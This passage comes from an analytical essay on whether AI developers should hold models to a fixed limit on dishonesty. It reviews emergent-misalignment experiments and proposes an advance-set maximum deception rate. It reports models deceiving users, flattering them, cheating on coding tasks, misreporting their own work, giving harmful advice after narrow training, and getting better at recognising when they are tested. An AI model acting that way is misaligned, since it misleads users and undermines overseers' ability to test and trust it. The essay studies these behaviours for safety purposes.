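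A developer can test the model independently and publish the results, so users can learn average rates of dishonesty without relying on what the model says about itself. But a programmer who knows the rate of dishonest coding summaries still won't know which ones to distrust, and checking them all would remove much of the benefit of using the model.

### Deception without measurable harm

Deceiving someone can also wrong them without harming them, as Southam wronged his patients. A chatbot might tell a customer that a cheaper product is out of stock when its instructions list it as available. The customer may be happy with the expensive one but has still lost the chance to make an informed choice, and this loss wouldn't appear in the harm column of a benefit-risk table.

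A model may not be the kind of thing that has duties, so it may not be able to wrong anyone. But its developer and the company that writes its instructions do have duties, and they are responsible if they knowingly let it deceive people. An honest mistake doesn't wrong the user in this way, and neither does a lie in a game or story the user asked for. Flattery is a borderline case, because a model that gives its real assessment when asked neutrally but a different one to please a user withholds something the user wanted to know, though perhaps nobody intended this.

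Someone who thinks only outcomes matter could still reject this argument, or could count each deception as a harm and give it a large weight. A large enough weight would work almost like a fixed requirement. The disagreement would then matter only for an update with an enormous benefit, such as one that prevented many deaths but led the model to produce a few more lies.

### Whether a small regression signals a wider fault

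Another argument for a fixed requirement is that a small loss of honesty may be a sign of a larger problem. This has some support from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which researchers train a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then find bad behaviour in unrelated conversations.

In the original study, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws, and the model then gave some users harmful advice unrelated to programming. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, with 6,000 questions in each. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct answers to the same questions didn't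 do this. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the smaller model OLMo 3 7B gave acceptable replies to more than 95% of test prompts before training on bad advice and misaligned replies to more than 40% afterwards.

The intent that the training examples imply seems to matter more than the errors themselves. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the effect largely disappears if the same faulty code is presented as material for a security course. Its own experiments traced the effect to patterns of internal activity that predated the training and correspond to a kind of character. Blocking these patterns during training reduced the rate of misaligned replies from 27.7% to zero. A model that learns to slip flaws into a customer's code may therefore be learning to act as a deceitful character, which would be a reason to worry more about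 deception than about mistakes.

#### Evidence on honesty in particular

Hu and colleagues tested whether the effect extends to honesty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on correct or wrong answers and measured its honesty under pressure. On one part of the test, it scored 56.9 after training on correct mathematics and 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics. On another part, it scored higher after wrong mathematics. When they mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data, at 1% of the total, honesty fell by 25% in one model and 8% in another. At somewhat higher shares of bad data, the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding barely changed, so a developer who looked only at capability could miss the drop in honesty.

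In another experiment, models learned from conversations with simulated users, and honesty fell even when only 10% of the users were biased. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the GPT-4o update, which used ratings from real users as a reward.

The broadest study is by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 narrow sets of bad examples and measured eight behaviours, leaving out test questions from the subject of the training. For each behaviour, they calculated

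Δ = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (1 − *r*₀)

where *r*₀ is the rate of bad replies before training and *r*₁ the rate afterwards. A rise from 10% to 40% gives Δ = 0.33, or a third of the largest possible increase. Training on sycophantic examples raised the other behaviours by an average of 0.33, and training on hallucinated answers by 0.31. Both figures are more than twice the result for wrong financial advice.

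These results suggest that training a model to flatter users or invent facts can also damage it in other ways. But the models differed greatly, with the average over all behaviours and training sets ranging from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points of capability, so some of its bad replies may have been plain mistakes. Qwen's result may be due to its unusual design, which the training method only partly changed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so repeating the training could also give different results.

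#### Contrary results

Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, also trained models to be sycophantic but found increases of less than 5 percentage points in other kinds of misalignment, including lying about facts. The two studies used different models, training examples and tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. The sycophantic models in the second study did become better at recognising when someone was testing them, which is worrying for a developer because it makes any later test of honesty less reliable.

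*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice along with ordinary chat data. Only one became noticeably misaligned, giving bad replies to 18% of unrelated questions, and the paper credits the chat data with protecting the others. This conflicts with the finding that 1% of bad data can be enough to misalign a model. Hu and colleagues' own results are also mixed, since Llama deceived less often with 5% bad data (21.1%) than with none (25.7%).

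Training that reduces one fault in a model can worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that training a model to answer more consistently reduced its cheating on tasks but made it more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research that found independent patterns for sycophancy and truthfulness inside a model. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on coding tasks, it became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

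Small effects in this field also need caution. Gupta and colleagues had different AI graders score identical replies and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the grader and the cut-off. They also trained a model on harmless but unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.9% of its coherent replies counted as misaligned. These grading problems are far too small to explain a change from more than 95% acceptable replies to more than 40% misaligned ones, but they might explain a change of a few percentage points.

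#### From experiments to updates

All these researchers knew what they had trained the model on. A developer who finds a regression has to reason backwards from the symptom to the cause, and there may be a harmless explanation, such as a greater willingness to guess. Suppose that 10% of updates have a wider fault, that 80% of these show a small loss of honesty, and that 30% of sound updates do too. The probability that an update with such a loss has the wider fault is then

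0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 23%

The loss more than doubles the probability that the update is unsound, but the update is still more likely to be sound. If only 5% of sound updates showed such a loss, that probability would be 64%. Nobody has measured these rates for commercial models. So a small regression is a good reason to run more tests before release, but not by itself to reject an update.

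Those tests should measure different behaviours separately. Domingues and colleagues found that training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31 but produced no misaligned answers on a widely used set of eight questions. If a developer finds a wider fault, it may be fairly easy to repair. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to completely reverse the damage from training on insecure code.

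### Which kinds call for a fixed limit

The arguments for a fixed requirement apply unevenly:

| Kind | Misleads users about reliability | Wrongs users without harm | May signal a wider fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Rarely | No | Little reason to think so |
| Overconfident guess | Yes | Rarely | Some evidence |
| Flattery | When users want an assessment | Sometimes | Conflicting evidence |
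| Deliberate deception | Often | Yes | Most plausible, but unproven |

A developer can reasonably weigh false beliefs against other benefits and harms. It can also weigh how often a model guesses, as long as the model makes clear that it is guessing. The margin for flattery should be strict when people ask for a judgment they will act on. The case for a fixed limit is strongest for deliberate deception, especially when the model misreports its own work or reliability.

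The limit could be a maximum rate that the developer sets in advance and doesn't raise for a more capable model. It can't be zero, since no test could show that a model never deceives anyone. In Anthropic's test of coding summaries, for example, a 5% limit would have allowed Fable 5 (4.6%) and stopped Mythos 5 (6.0%), however well it wrote code. The older Sonnet 4.6 would have failed by a wide margin, so a developer could adopt such a limit only once its models could meet it.

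Choosing a limit of 5% instead of 4% is itself a trade-off between honesty and progress, and the FDA makes a similar choice when it decides how much evidence counts as "substantial". But the developer chooses the limit before it knows how much it would gain from breaking it.

There could be exceptions, as there are for informed consent, but better performance at coding would not qualify for one. If the current version is encouraging people to harm themselves and the only available repair slightly exceeds the limit on deception, keeping the current version would be hard to justify. The developer could release the repair for a fixed period, tell users about the fault, and have someone outside the product team confirm in writing that no better option was ready.
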